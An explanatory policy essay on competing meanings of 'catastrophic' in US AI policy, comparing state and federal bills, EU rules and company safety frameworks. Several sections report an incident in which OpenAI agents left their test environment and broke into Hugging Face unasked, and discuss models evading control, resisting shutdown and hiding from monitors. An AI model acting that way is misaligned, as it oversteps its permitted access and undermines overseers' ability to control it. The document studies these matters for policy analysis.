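# What "catastrophic" means in AI policy, and how its meanings shape political alliances

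## Four things people mean by an AI catastrophe

Since about 2023, legislators, AI companies and campaign groups in the United States have argued over how to prevent an AI catastrophe, but they do not all have the same catastrophe in mind. Some mean economic ruin, whether from AI itself or from rules that cripple the AI industry. Some fear that China will build the most powerful systems first. Others fear that somebody will use AI to make a weapon that kills many people. Still others fear that AI systems will act against their developers' intentions and that nobody will be able to stop them. These differences matter because a measure that guards against one outcome may do nothing about another, or even make it more likely.

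The September 2026 dispute over slowing AI development is a good example. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. First, AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and it might advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to do this. The break-in hurt no one and cost little, but Amodei thought that a more capable swarm "could have caused catastrophic damage".

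President Trump saw the slowdown as the danger. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters two days later (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The next day, he called AI takeover a hoax in a social media post and warned that regulation would drive the industry into "oblivion and bankruptcy" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The industry also split. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind sided with Amodei, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia did not (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

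### The four meanings

In the economic sense, a catastrophe is a loss of money or livelihoods. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, told the Senate in February 2026 that AI and robotics "could replace nearly 100 million jobs in America over the next decade", according to the Congressional Record. Opponents of regulation also warn of economic losses, but from halting AI progress rather than from AI itself. *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March, argued in May that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy".

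In the national-defeat meaning, the catastrophe is a rival state, usually China, gaining a decisive lead in AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said on September 13, 2026, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). This is a short version of the handicap argument, the claim that a safety rule slows American developers and so helps China.

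Under the mass-casualty meaning, a catastrophe is an event that kills or injures many people, such as an attack with a weapon built with AI's help. In such cases, a human attacker causes the harm, and the AI model supplies a skill the attacker lacked. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote in September 2026 that he was working on a bill about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", as Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*.

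In the loss-of-control meaning, an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intent, and people cannot stop it. No person has to intend the harm. On September 16, 2026, a group of campaign organizations wrote to Senate leaders about "AI models escaping human oversight and even committing cybersecurity crimes". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the letter.

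Neither Sanders nor Johnson used the word "catastrophe" in the sentences above. They belong here because each was naming the outcome he thought policy must avoid above all, which is how Cruz and the campaigners use the word. A study that counted only uses of the word would miss much of the argument.

### How the meanings overlap and conflict

A single event can easily fit more than one of these four meanings, because they describe different aspects of an event. The economic and mass-casualty meanings describe a kind of harm, loss of control describes how harm comes about, and national defeat describes who comes out ahead.

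A large cyberattack can fit all four meanings. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm like OpenAI's might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In that scenario, loss of control causes the catastrophe, and economic loss is the measure of it. If the botnet also shut down hospitals, people would die. If it crippled American networks but not China's, it would shift the balance between the two countries. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, covered nearly all of this in one sentence of a letter to three Chinese AI companies. "Neither the US nor China wins if humans lose control of this technology," he wrote, or if AI sets off an economic, biological or nuclear crisis. IANS reported on the letter in *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI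 risks* (2026).

The conflicts are harder to deal with. Slowing development gives researchers time to learn why AI systems misbehave, which should lower the danger of losing control. According to Johnson, it also raises the danger of losing to China. Whether both are true depends on how long the delay is, how large the American lead is, and what China does in the meantime. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk. Sacks feared in June that the United States would overreact and "hand this incredible technology to China", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. If the American lead is shorter than the delay, the United States could lose that lead by slowing down alone. That helps explain why Amodei's plan includes coordination among companies and, if possible, with authoritarian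 governments.

There is little evidence about whether China would join an AI slowdown. Khanna had asked DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI to join one, and when they did not answer by his September 22 deadline, he took that as a refusal. But the silence of three companies does not establish the Chinese government's policy, and China was pursuing its own AI governance, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

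Fear of China can also be a reason to support safety rules. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, members of both parties warned that the United States would lose its technological edge unless it strengthened safeguards, according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026). Someone who thinks of an AI catastrophe as national defeat can therefore reject the argument that safety rules handicap the United States.

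The economic meaning is just as ambiguous. Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that AI-related stocks fell worldwide on the Monday after the slowdown call. An opponent of the slowdown could read the fall as an early sign of what a slowdown would cost. A supporter could reply that investors were reacting to the industry's own leaders describing their products as dangerous. The price drop alone is not enough to tell which of them is right.

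### Where the word came from

Insurers used "catastrophe" as a technical term long before anyone applied it to AI. Property Claim Services, a firm that tracks losses for American insurers, assigns a catastrophe number to an event that it expects to cause at least $25 million in insured property losses and affect many policyholders. American disaster law has been looser. The Stafford Act of 1988, which governs federal disaster relief, lets the president decide when a "natural catastrophe" is severe enough to count as a major disaster. In 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, Congress defined a "catastrophic incident" as one that causes extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption, including to the economy or national morale.

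Scholars then used the word for much larger events. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, wrote *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) about events that seem very unlikely but would do harm so great and sudden that they would break with everything before them. His examples included asteroid strikes, bioterrorism and runaway machines. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, set rough thresholds. It counted an event as a global catastrophe if it killed 10 million people or did $10 trillion in damage, but not if it killed 10,000 or did $10 billion in damage, and it left the range in between open. The book included a chapter on artificial intelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky, alongside chapters on pandemics and nuclear war.

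This vocabulary entered AI policy in 2023, when a widely signed statement compared AI's extinction risk with that of pandemics and nuclear war. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The signatories did not have to agree on what kind of harm or how much of it this meant.

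People have never agreed on how large a catastrophe must be. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a definition close to the scholarly one, several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and remarks that the categories in this literature seem "fairly subjective". Its own six catastrophic risks are weapons, cyberattacks, two kinds of loss of control, environmental harm and geopolitical conflict. It leaves out mass unemployment, which Sanders would surely include. Anthropic's proposed safety bill sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, according to *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026). The monetary thresholds alone range from the insurers' $25 million to Bostrom and Ćirković's $10 trillion, a factor of 400,000.

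### Framing, problem definition and coalition

Framing means describing an issue in a way that emphasizes some of its features over others. The political communication scholar Robert Entman gave the idea its standard form in *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm* (1993). Because a frame works by selection, it need not contain anything false.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, framed AI risk in several ways within a year. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would have the Energy Department test advanced models and collect data on threats to critical infrastructure, loss of control, and damage to competition and labor markets (Reason, 2025). In the spring of 2026, Hawley recommended the bill as a way of "tracking the national security risks" (Raw Story, *Clueless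 Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, 2026). By mid-September, he and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on it because of "rogue AI agent swarms", in a letter that Solender obtained.

A problem definition goes further than a frame. It is an account of what is wrong and who is responsible, and a proposal is based on it. At a hearing on September 30, Hawley asked whether AI developers should be liable for the harm their systems do. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said, as Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. A lawsuit is the natural remedy if the problem is uncompensated harm, but it comes too late if the problem is a machine that nobody can stop, for which the natural remedy is an off switch. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed one in their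 AI Kill Switch Act, which Yona says would require certain AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut down or slow dangerous systems.

A coalition is a set of people and groups who back or oppose the same measure, whether or not for the same reasons. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by Bruce Yandle, gives the classic example. Both groups favored laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because the laws were good for business. The signers of the September letter to Senate leaders are another example, ranging from the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that tends to appeal to conservatives, to Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left. They agreed on "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" and on binding government standards.

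Vagueness helps with this. Deborah Stone argued in *Policy Paradox and Political Reason* (1988) that ambiguous language lets people support one policy while reading different things into it. The bill that Cruz was drafting with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was ambiguous in this way in September. Cruz spoke of biological and nuclear threats, while Klobuchar spoke more broadly of "the risks posed by AI systems". Both descriptions could be sincere, and neither senator had yet had to defend a public text. The ambiguity becomes a problem when drafters must specify which events the law covers, because they may leave out the catastrophe that some supporters had in mind.

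A word can also keep people out of a coalition from the start. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, object that AI safety researchers often limit their field to catastrophic risks from future systems, which marginalizes work on bias or privacy. They distinguish the concept people believe they are using from the one they actually use to classify cases. In politics, similarly, a senator may say that "catastrophe" covers every serious harm and then sponsor a bill that deals only with weapons. The bill is the better guide to what the senator will act on.

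### The institutions involved

Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Neither party had that many in 2026, so a serious AI bill needed real support from both, beyond a token co-sponsor. States can pass their own AI laws, and a large state's rules may affect companies across the country, but Congress can override state laws through preemption. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would also have overridden state AI laws. The signers of the ARI letter warned Congress against trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Someone who wants federal safety rules can therefore still oppose a bill that contains them because it also overrides state laws.

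The president can act alone through executive orders. These direct federal agencies, but they cannot replace a statute, and a later president can revoke them. Many AI proposals assign new duties to the Commerce Department, which already administers export controls on advanced chips and helps develop technical standards.

### Do words make alliances?

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) argues that wording can ruin alliances. In his view, some of the loudest voices on AI risk in 2023 and 2024 used "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought a backlash was inevitable. He may be right, but companies that disliked regulation had reasons to resist it whatever the wording, and we can't test whether calmer language would have prevented the backlash.

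Alliances could also shape the wording. Politicians who already want to work together may look for a description that both can use with their own voters. Hawley and Blumenthal were partners on their bill many months before agent swarms became a new argument for it, so that argument cannot explain why they teamed up, though it may have helped them recruit others.

Alternatively, a frightening incident may change both what legislators say and whom they work with. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on July 23, days after the break-in at Hugging Face became public, and Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, presented the bill as a response to the hack. Solender observed that crises are now the most common occasion for cooperation between the parties. If this account is right, crediting the language for that cooperation overlooks the incident that caused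 it. All three accounts can be partly true, so it is more useful to ask how much each explains.

Legal texts show which meaning would carry legal force, but not why the drafters chose it. Speeches and company documents show who used which meaning and when, though people choose public words with an audience in mind. The best way to check whether wording has any effect is an experiment in which researchers show randomly chosen groups different warnings about the same policy and compare their support. The results may not hold for senators, who have party leaders and donors to worry about, unlike survey respondents. Ordinary surveys can identify which fears voters in both parties share, but not whether a shared fear came from a slogan or from the news.

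The history of a state bill can show the order of events, such as whether supporters joined before or after its language changed. Comparing Congress before and after an incident tests the role of events more directly, but within about a week in September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI might kill everyone, Amodei published his plan, stocks fell, and Trump called the danger a hoax. Any of these could have caused a change in Congress. Comparing federal bills can show whether some meanings of "catastrophic" attract sponsors from both parties more often than others. But there are only a few such bills, and they differ in how much power they would give the government as well as in the catastrophe their sponsors describe. A mild bill about losing control of AI might win more support than a harsh one about bioweapons simply because it is mild.

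## What bills and laws count as catastrophic

People who draft bills, unlike senators warning of catastrophe, usually have to specify how much harm counts as catastrophic, because companies have to know when to file a report and judges have to know when a company has broken the law. Most American bills and laws therefore combine a casualty threshold, a monetary threshold and a list of things the AI model must have done.

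California wrote the first of these definitions in SB 1047, which defined a "critical harm" and which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which defined a "catastrophic risk", and other drafters copied that definition. New York's RAISE Act still defined critical harm when the legislature passed it in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December with amendments that substituted California's definition. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* treats the two as identical. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois's frontier law, SB 315 (known as AISMA), with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

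In the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats most of California's definition word for word, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets much lower numerical thresholds. Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act sets no numerical thresholds.

| Text | Term | People harmed | Money lost | What the AI must have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Critical harm | "Mass casualties", with no number | $500 million or more | Helped make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; attacked critical infrastructure or gave precise instructions for doing so; or acted criminally with limited human oversight. Comparable grave harms also count |
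| RAISE Act as passed (New York, June 2025) | Critical harm | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | $1 billion or more | Helped make or use such a weapon, or acted criminally with no meaningful human intervention |
| SB 53 (California, in force since January 2026) and RAISE Act as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Gave expert-level help with such a weapon; carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evaded control |
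| FRONTIER Act (federal bill, July 2026 text) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | As in SB 53, but any weapons help that is not publicly available counts, and so does help with cyber weapons |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (federal bill, 2025) | Adverse AI incident | No number | No number | Escaped control, threatened critical infrastructure, served a foreign adversary as a weapon, or eroded competition or labor markets, among other things |
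| AI Kill Switch Act (federal bill, July 2026 text) | Covered incident | 10 or more dead | $100 million or more in economic damages | Acted in a way its developer or operator did not intend. Resisting shutdown, hiding from monitors or pursuing an unintended goal counts even without harm |

Summaries of these texts often state the numbers imprecisely. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) gives the threshold as "50+" deaths or serious injuries, but the bill requires more than 50, so an accident that caused exactly 50 would not qualify.

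Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since revised the bill she led with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revised version has no binding federal safety standards and leaves stronger state laws alone. They compare it with two newer proposals. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would let a Commerce Department center limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. That limit would apply before anyone gets hurt, so the draft treats loss of control as a danger in its own right.

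### SB 53's formula, clause by clause

Nearly every phrase in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk narrows the law. The definition covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the deaths, injuries or property losses in the table. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the things the law lists.

"Foreseeable" excludes harms that a careful developer could not have anticipated, and "material" excludes remote ones. The statute sets no probability for either word, so a developer that estimates the chance of a disaster at one in 10,000 has to decide, at least at first, whether that is material. Gluck notes that neither California nor New York explicitly requires any specific test, which gives developers considerable discretion.

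The model also has to "materially contribute" to the harm, though it need not be the main cause. New York's original bill was easier on developers when another person did the actual harm. The developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, and the other person's act had to be a foreseeable "probable consequence" of those activities. The amendments removed both conditions.

Deaths and serious injuries count together. An explosion that killed 30 people would not reach the threshold, but one that killed 30 and seriously injured another 21 would.

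Property can be tangible or intangible, so a burned factory counts and a destroyed database presumably does too. A fall in the value of shares doesn't count, so a stock market drop can't qualify as a catastrophe by itself. If a rogue model wrecked a bank's computers, the cost of replacing them would count toward the $1 billion, but the drop in the bank's share price would not. The share price would fall partly because of the damage to the computers, so including both would count some of the loss twice.

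SB 53 does not define where a "single incident" ends and the next begins, which is a problem now that developers run swarms of agents that can attack many targets at once. If a model ran 1,000 separate frauds and stole $2 million in each, the total would be $2 billion, but none would come near the threshold if each fraud counted as its own incident. SB 1047, by contrast, expressly counted a series of cyberattacks.

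The list of behaviors has three items. The first is giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is evading the control of the developer or user. If a human hacker directs a model step by step through a $2 billion cyberattack, none of the three seems to apply, because a human is overseeing the model and the model is obeying. The FRONTIER Act narrows this gap by adding cyber weapons to the first item.

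SB 53 lists evading control only as one of the ways a model can cause harm. A model that escapes has not caused a catastrophe under SB 53 unless the escape leads to enough casualties or property losses.

The formula ends with three exclusions. It excludes harm from information that a model gives out if people could find much the same information elsewhere. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software, unless the model materially contributed to the harm. Finally, it excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If the armed forces lawfully used a frontier model to plan a strike that killed hundreds of people, those deaths would be outside the definition.

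### Six events

The differences are easier to see with particular events. Assume that the companies and models involved are large enough for each law to apply.

In the first event, a model escapes its developer's control, attacks a power company and does $600 million in damage without hurting anyone. In the second, an escaped model attacks a chemical plant, killing 30 people but causing no other serious injuries and little property damage. In the third, a new model frightens investors into selling, and the stock market loses $1 trillion in value. In the fourth, employers replace two million workers with AI systems that work as intended. In the fifth, Chinese developers take a clear lead over American ones. In the sixth, a model escapes its test environment and harms nobody.

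"Yes" in the table means the event meets the text's main definition. "Report only" means it does not, but the developer would probably have to report it to the government under a separate clause on incidents.

| Event | SB 1047 | RAISE as passed | SB 53 and RAISE as amended | FRONTIER Act, July text | Risk Evaluation Act | Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 million cyberattack | Yes | Report only | No | Report only | Yes | Yes |
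| 30 deaths | Unclear | Report only | Report only | Report only | Yes | Yes |
| Stock-market crash | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Two million lost jobs | No | No | No | No | Probably | No |
| Chinese lead in AI | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Harmless escape | Report only | Report only | No | Report only | Yes | Yes, outside structured testing |

The cyberattack would have been a critical harm under SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, but its damage is $400 million below the threshold in SB 53, which he signed. It is unclear whether the 30 deaths would have counted under SB 1047, because the bill never said how many casualties are "mass" casualties. Under SB 53, the developer would at least have to report the deaths, since the law's incident clause covers any loss of control that kills someone.

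A few changes to the facts would change the answers. If a terrorist had killed the 30 people with a weapon that a model helped design, the Kill Switch Act might not apply. Its casualty clause covers AI conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that "causes" the deaths, and lawyers could dispute whether a model that helped design the weapon caused them. If a malfunctioning trading agent had set off the stock-market crash, the Act probably would apply, because it counts "economic damages" without excluding losses in share prices.

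Most of these texts count economic harm as catastrophic only when it is damage to property. Job losses do not qualify, because a job is not property, the losses do not come from a single incident, and the AI has not done any of the things listed. Only the Risk Evaluation Act, which refers to labor markets, is clearly broad enough to include them. The forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, a June 2026 draft called the Great American AI Act, dealt with jobs separately. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, it included disclosure requirements for mass layoffs related to AI.

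No text in the table counts a Chinese lead as a catastrophe. Their rules on theft come closest. Under the FRONTIER Act, unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that make the model work) is a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt. If Chinese spies copied an American model, the theft would therefore have to be reported. In California, a theft of weights is such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. People who fear national defeat above all would find that condition odd, because they see the theft itself as the harm.

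### Systemic risk in Europe

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines "systemic risk" without a minimum number of deaths. The risk must come from the most capable general-purpose models and significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the 10^26 threshold in SB 53.

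This covers much more than the American formula. The cyberattack and the 30 deaths would very likely qualify. A lawyer could argue that the market crash and the lost jobs harm society as a whole, though that argument is far from certain to succeed. A Chinese lead would still not count, because it is not an effect of any particular model. The threshold for reporting is also lower, since the Act defines "serious incident" to include one that leads, even indirectly, to a single death.

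In practice the EU has moved closer to the American list. Its 2025 code of practice names four systemic risks that developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Only manipulation has no counterpart in SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus on regulating frontier models by having developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. That consensus is about procedure, and people can still disagree about what the procedure should prevent. The EU's broad definition is also harder to apply, because a developer can't easily test for harm to society as a whole, whereas "more than 50 people" is at least clear.

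### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk, but it does not specify how much risk is too much. The FRONTIER Act does, in a way, by defining "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

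The obvious way to follow the bill is to multiply probability by magnitude, though the bill does not require it. Suppose a company expects $8 billion in benefits from a new model, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the model will help somebody build a weapon that kills 10,000 people. The US Transportation Department values preventing one death at a little over $13 million when it judges safety rules. At $13 million each, 10,000 deaths come to $130 billion, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of them comes to $130 million. The benefits are about 60 times larger than that. The expected harm would outweigh them only if the chance of the attack were at least about 1 in 16.

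For a larger disaster, such as a weapon that could kill 100 million people, a developer could go ahead only if the chance of it happening were below about 1 in 160,000. An estimate of 1 in a million would therefore allow the developer to proceed, while an estimate of 1 in 100,000 would not, and no test can show which estimate is right for an event that has never happened.

There is a good argument for weighing benefits, because any very capable model carries some risk of catastrophe. A rule that allowed no such risk would ban all these models, including those that might speed up medical research. American courts have long reasoned in a similar way about negligence. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, people are negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

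But Hand's formula applies to each precaution separately, whereas the FRONTIER Act's definition compares total benefits with total risk. In the example above, suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 20 and a $1 million safeguard would halve it. The company would have to pay for the safeguard under Hand's formula. It could leave the safeguard out under the FRONTIER Act's definition, because the benefits already outweigh the risk, unless another part of the bill required it. The definition also doesn't take into account who gets the benefits and who bears the risk.

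ARI objected that AI companies would do the weighing themselves when they have "a strong incentive to release risky AI systems". The bill partly addresses this by requiring the largest developers to have a licensed outside organization assess whether they reach acceptable levels of mitigation. ARI also acknowledged that the government could halt a deployment. The company would still make the first decision to release a model.

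### Why OpenAI did not have to report the breach

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California law required developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But the law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, which means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. (Gluck adds loss of property to this item, but the statute does not.) The fourth is a model's use of deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater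 catastrophic risk.

This last item does not apply within an evaluation designed to bring out the deceptive behavior, and KQED reads the law as expressly excluding the kind of test that OpenAI was running. That reading may be too hasty. A prosecutor could argue that the exclusion does not apply because OpenAI had designed its test to measure how well the models could hack, and had not asked them to leave the test environment. The prosecutor would still have to show that exploiting a software flaw is a deceptive technique, and that the episode demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would have had a respectable defense on both points.

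The definitions that California and New York discarded would have fitted the breach better. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would both have required a report within 72 hours of certain incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. These included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", which looks very much like what happened in the breach. New York's amendments adopted California's definition of an incident but kept the 72-hour deadline, so New York's regulator would hear about incidents sooner than California's, but about fewer kinds of incident than under the original act.

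The corresponding item in the FRONTIER Act reads, in full, "Loss of control of such model." It requires no injury and has no exception for tests, and the July bill gave developers 72 hours to report. On a natural reading, it covers the Hugging Face breach and also an escape after which the model does nothing. But the bill does not define loss of control, so a company could say it never lost control of a model it could switch off at any time.

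Reporting a model's escape does not prevent the next one. Because of the breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed in August to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

The Kill Switch Act might not have covered the breach. It counts loss of control even when it causes no harm, but only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so it arguably ended when the models reached the internet, but the bill sets no such condition for other structured testing. This exception could matter a great deal, because developers are often still testing the models they understand least.

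### How high should the threshold be?

One argument for a high threshold is that it limits the number of reports officials receive. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, told KQED that AI systems will sometimes try to break out of their test environments. If developers had to report every attempt, officials might receive thousands of reports and miss the few that mattered. A high threshold also gives companies certainty and leaves smaller harms to the criminal and liability laws that already deal with them. Lawmakers who worry that safety rules will slow American companies can more easily accept a law that applies only to disasters.

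But an agency that hears only about disasters can't learn much before one happens. Aviation regulators recognized this long ago. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to a system that NASA runs, and most of the incidents they report hurt no one. AI companies have so far chosen what to disclose. When KQED reported on the breach, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, though others may have had them too. The September letter that ARI published said companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models".

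A high threshold works especially badly for loss of control. Fifty casualties is a reasonable measure of how serious a chemical attack was, but a model that escapes and copies itself onto other computers may have hurt nobody by the time its developer notices, and the lack of injuries is little guide to what it could do next. SB 53 compensates slightly by requiring large developers to send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. An escape might appear in a summary, but only if the company included it in its assessment.

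The concern about too many reports is a good reason to define incidents carefully, but a weaker reason to require reports only after injuries, since actual escapes are much rarer than attempts. It makes more sense to set different thresholds for different government powers. Reporting is a small burden on a company, so the law can require it even after a harmless escape. An order to shut down a model could cost billions and cut off many users, so it should require a stronger justification. The July version of the FRONTIER Act took roughly this approach. It required a report after a loss of control, but let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

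Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered it a strong law but thought there was more work to do. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that a law covering only the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security". SB 53 is open to the same criticism, since it also applies only to models above a certain size.

### Guessing at motives

Drafters often copy definitions from other bills, so five texts with the same definition are not five independent judgments about what a catastrophe is. Nor do the definitions necessarily show what legislators fear. The FRONTIER Act's list of crimes (murder, assault, extortion and theft) is the same as the one in California's SB 53, which may mean only that congressional staff copied it. Using language that companies already comply with also makes a bill easier to defend.

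Compromise also makes legislators' motives hard to infer. When New York amended the RAISE Act, it made the law stricter by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to just over 50, but it also narrowed the incident clause. New York most likely made both changes to match California's law, so neither is good evidence that legislators had become more or less worried.

Omissions are even harder to interpret. A bill may leave out unemployment because its sponsors do not care about it, because another committee handles labor policy, or because they plan to deal with it elsewhere, as with the Great American AI Act's layoff provision.

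Dates are more helpful because they can rule out explanations. The text of the Kill Switch Act has a drafting stamp of July 13, 2026, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. News of the breach may explain when the sponsors introduced the bill, but it can't explain the wording. It also can't explain why the FRONTIER Act weighs benefits against risk, because that provision was already in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026), which is stamped June 2.

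## What AI companies and campaigners say they fear

AI companies began to define catastrophe before American legislators did. In its first safety policy, in September 2023, Anthropic gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. Other developers published policies too, and these became a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI rules, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. But the legislators set the threshold for catastrophe much lower than the companies had.

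### Four companies' definitions

OpenAI sets a much higher threshold for severe harm in its own decision-making than in its legal compliance. The *Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 policy that guides the company's decisions, defines "severe harm" as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to comply with California and EU law, uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" only $200 billion, the internal thresholds are 40 and 200 times as high.

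The gap matters most for cyberattacks. The White House put the cost of NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack that spread around the world in 2017, at more than $10 billion. A repeat could well pass SB 53's threshold but would do only about a twentieth of the damage that OpenAI calls severe.

Companies mainly use these definitions to decide which abilities to test for, so a high threshold doesn't make a company careless. A model that could help a novice grow a dangerous virus might cause 60 deaths or 60,000, and the test for that ability is the same. A company doesn't necessarily stop when a model fails such a test. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by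 strengthening the safeguards for Astra's release.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer uses figures to define "catastrophic risk". It uses the term for the most severe harms AI could do, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company prefers this plain meaning to any statutory definition and deals with SB 53's numbers in separate documents. One category in the policy covers new chemical or biological weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Governments have reported about seven million deaths from COVID-19, about 140,000 times SB 53's threshold for deaths.

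Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, distinguishes "severe" from "significant" harm, but its main text sets no threshold in deaths or dollars for either. Google mostly assesses what a model can do, such as whether it would help attackers with modest resources cause severe harm. When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. This makes sense for one company, because a terrorist who can already use a rival's model gains little from Google's. But if every developer reasons this way, one company's release of a capable model with weak safeguards lowers the standard for all of them.

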